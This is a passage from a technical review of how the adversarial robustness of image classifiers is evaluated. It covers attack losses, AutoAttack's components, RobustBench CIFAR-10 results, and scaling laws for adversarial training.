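### Cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss and targets

The loss that a test attack maximises can affect robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit more than the attack's step size does. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes, with and without momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The version that was most often strongest reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. An automatically chosen step size lowered these averages by only about another point.

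The gap varies greatly between networks. It was almost 39 points for one CIFAR-10 network, because the cross-entropy gradient was rounded to zero at nearly every pixel value. The MMA network had no such gap. With automatic step sizes, its accuracy was 49.36% under the cross-entropy loss and 50.25% under the Carlini-Wagner loss. An attack that aimed at each wrong class in turn reduced its accuracy to 41.74%, so a researcher who tried only the first two attacks could have wrongly concluded that the result was reliable.

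Targeting each wrong class separately helps when the highest-scoring one is not the easiest to reach. Suppose class A's score is 1 below the true class's and gains on it by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, while class B's score is 3 below but gains 4 per unit in a different direction. If the perturbation is limited to a distance of 1, an attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss moves towards A and ends with A still 0.5 behind. An attack aimed at B crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.75.

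The accuracies below, all from Croce and Hein, show how much this matters when comparing training methods. "Reported" is the figure from each original paper.

| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, each class in turn | All four attacks | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| MMA | 50.12% | 41.74% | 41.44% | 47.18% |

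The MMA network is 5.4 points more robust than the standard one under cross-entropy alone, but 2.6 points less robust under all four attacks. Using many attacks does not prevent overestimates of robustness either, since Ding and colleagues used 320 to obtain the reported 47.18%.

Placing examples at the boundary does not always have this effect. For the DDN and MMA networks trained under L2 limits, robust accuracy under cross-entropy PGD was within 0.2 points of that under the full set of attacks.

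### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and it survives all four:

- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size;
- APGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits;
- FAB aimed at the same nine classes, which looks for the shortest perturbation and succeeds if that is within the limit;
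- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients.

APGD takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. This lets it explore the allowed region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

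The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. In its untargeted form it is

DLR(x) = −m(x) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where m(x) is the logit margin and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −1/4. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves it at −1/4, so a network cannot weaken the attack just by having larger or smaller logits. The targeted form replaces the best rival in the margin with the chosen class, and subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the divisor.

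Different attacks fail on different networks. On a network that activates only the strongest units in each layer, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. On another network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted version of APGD. Targeted APGD was the most reliable of the four attacks, never leaving accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best attack did on the same network.

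*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic convergence checks and the diversity of its attacks. Fixed settings prevent researchers from tuning the attack badly when they test their own defences. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard because evaluation errors had often led to overestimates of robustness.

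AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test, and the leaderboard also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence. One network on the leaderboard was built on another network. Its accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% under an attack that reuses adversarial examples from the underlying network.

### Six training methods under one test

The table gives RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, except for TRADES and GAIRAT, whose tests used a limit of 0.031, about 1% smaller. WRN stands for wide residual network, followed by its depth and width. For reference, the table also includes a PGD-trained network from Rice and colleagues and a network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that used extra images.

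| Training | Architecture | Extra data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | WRN-34-10 | No | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | No | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Friendly | WRN-34-10 | No | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| PGD, Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | No | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| MMA | WRN-28-4 | No | 84.36% | 41.44% |
| MART | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 87.50% | 56.29% |
| GAIRAT | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 89.36% | 59.64% |
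| Unlabelled data | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |

Only the first three networks share an architecture and use no extra data. Most of friendly adversarial training's apparent 9.5-point gain over standard PGD training probably comes from the TRADES loss. The leaderboard entry's clean accuracy of 84.52% is close to the 84.39% that Zhang and colleagues published for early stopping combined with TRADES, and well below the 87% to 89% of friendly training on its own. If the entry is the combined version, it should be compared with TRADES. Its robust accuracy is 0.4 points higher than that of TRADES, or 43 of the 10,000 test images, and its clean accuracy is 0.4 points lower.

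The standard PGD network in this table is also a weak baseline. In the comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, PGD training reached 53% to 54% under AutoAttack, and TRADES led by about one point or less, compared with nine points here. Changes in the training recipe affected the robust accuracy of standard PGD training more than any change in example placement has in a comparison of this kind.

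With extra data, GAIRAT scores only 0.1 points above the reference network, and MART scores 3.2 points below it. GAIRAT's high score in the table is therefore little evidence that its weighting helps, and without extra data GAIRAT reached only 46% under AutoAttack. The MMA network is much narrower than the others and has no direct counterpart here.

### Boundary examples and PGD in the same norm

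DDN training beat a PGD network by 11.5 points at an L2 limit of 0.5, but that PGD network had been trained for L∞. Croce and Hein also tested a ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues had trained with PGD under an L2 limit of 128/255 (about 0.5). It had 88.67% clean accuracy and 67.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 89.05% and 66.44% for the DDN network and 88.02% and 66.09% for the MMA network trained for L2.

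When the norms match, the DDN network no longer leads the PGD network but trails it by 1.2 points, even though it is larger. The SuperDeepFool network scores 0.6 points above the DDN network, so it would also trail slightly. This removes the largest reported gain from training on examples that only just cross the boundary, but it does not show that PGD examples are better, because the networks also differ in architecture, training limit and schedule.

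Other changes to training have had larger effects in this norm. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard lists 73.66% for a WRN-34-10 trained without extra data using adversarial weight perturbation, a method for reducing robust overfitting. That is six points above the ResNet-18, although some of the difference must come from the larger network.

### Data, model size and compute

On the leaderboard in April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network trained without additional images had 58.09% accuracy under AutoAttack at the L∞ limit of 8/255. All 37 entries above it used extra images, either real or from a generative model. The highest confirmed accuracy was 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

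Some entries come from the same paper and differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much extra data and network size each contribute. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% accuracy without extra data and 65.88% with it, a gain of almost nine points. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million generated images to train networks of three sizes. Accuracy rose from 58.63% for a ResNet-18 to 63.44% for a mid-sized network and 66.11% for a WRN-70-16, a total gain of over seven points.

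The quality of the generated images matters too. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with a WRN-70-16 and 50 million images, 4.6 points more than the earlier work reached with 100 million. Other settings may also have changed between the two papers. The same method ranks first for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, with 42.67% under AutoAttack.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied these causes together. They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. One of their formulas for the resulting test loss is

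L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E depend on image quality. With good images, the fitted formula implies that model size and data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. With poor images, more of the compute should go to the model.

The formula also implied that the previous best network, the WRN-70-16 with 70.69%, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training compute for a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained it on more images, and reached 71.59%. Their best network, which used more compute and 300 million generated images, scored another 2.1 points higher.

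All these networks used the same training attack, ten PGD steps of 2/255 with the TRADES loss. The gains therefore cannot come from a different method of generating examples. Their positions relative to the boundary still changed, because fewer PGD examples cross the boundary of a more robust network.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited data and compute. They estimate that reaching human performance by adding data and compute would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the kind current in 2024. Their best network misclassified 2,629 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label the altered images, and the researchers used the results to judge that 727 were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. Excluding those images raises the network's robust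 accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The panel was small and not independent, so the exact share is uncertain. But if a quarter of the remaining errors are on images that people also misread, some of the missing robust accuracy at 8/255 is not worth gaining. Preliminary results suggest that the training attack also produces invalid images. This is a new reason to test stopping PGD early on very robust networks, where its later steps may turn a picture into a recognisable example of another class.

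### Progress since 2024

Later work has not clearly beaten the record. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. A modified attack that replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks MeanSparse first by its AutoAttack score and lists no CIFAR-10 network newer than 2024.

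Bunzel compares the clean accuracy of robust networks with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard networks for the L∞ limit average 7.6 points lower, and those for the L2 limit of 0.5 average 3.5 points lower. A training method that gains clean accuracy at equal robustness, as friendly and helper-based training reportedly do, would therefore be useful even if it never set a robustness record.

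*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) examines scale more broadly, in 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more data. Most of this variation comes from ordinary training choices, so it is not evidence about where adversarial training examples should lie.

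### Tests of placement at large scale

The leaderboard allows a few rough comparisons between placement methods on larger datasets. For example, helper-based training and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) both used a million generated images and the same two architectures.

| Training | Architecture | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing Data Augmentation | ResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
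| Helper-based | ResNet-18 | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| Fixing Data Augmentation | WRN-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.75% |
| Helper-based | WRN-28-10 | 88.16% | 60.97% |

Helper-based training has almost the same robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy, by 3.3 points on the small network and 0.8 on the large one. Two different groups trained these networks, so the helper examples may not account for all of the difference in clean accuracy, but Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli also reported higher clean accuracy with helper examples.

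DyART, which trains on boundary points, reached 93.69% accuracy on clean images and 63.89% under AutoAttack with a WRN-28-10 and 10 million generated images. *Better Diffusion Models* reached 92.44% and 67.31% with the same architecture and 20 million generated images. DyART was less robust, though it had higher clean accuracy and used half as many generated images.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary placement alone at this scale. The recent experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, which change perturbations image by image, used ResNet-18 networks on small datasets. Wang and colleagues also used a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100, to compare their method with nine others from the previous five years.

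Researchers could test this directly by training the smaller networks of Bartoldson and colleagues with full PGD and again with early-stopped PGD, keeping the images, loss and schedule the same. They could then fit the scaling formula to each set of results. If placement matters only when data are scarce, the two curves should meet as the number of images grows.
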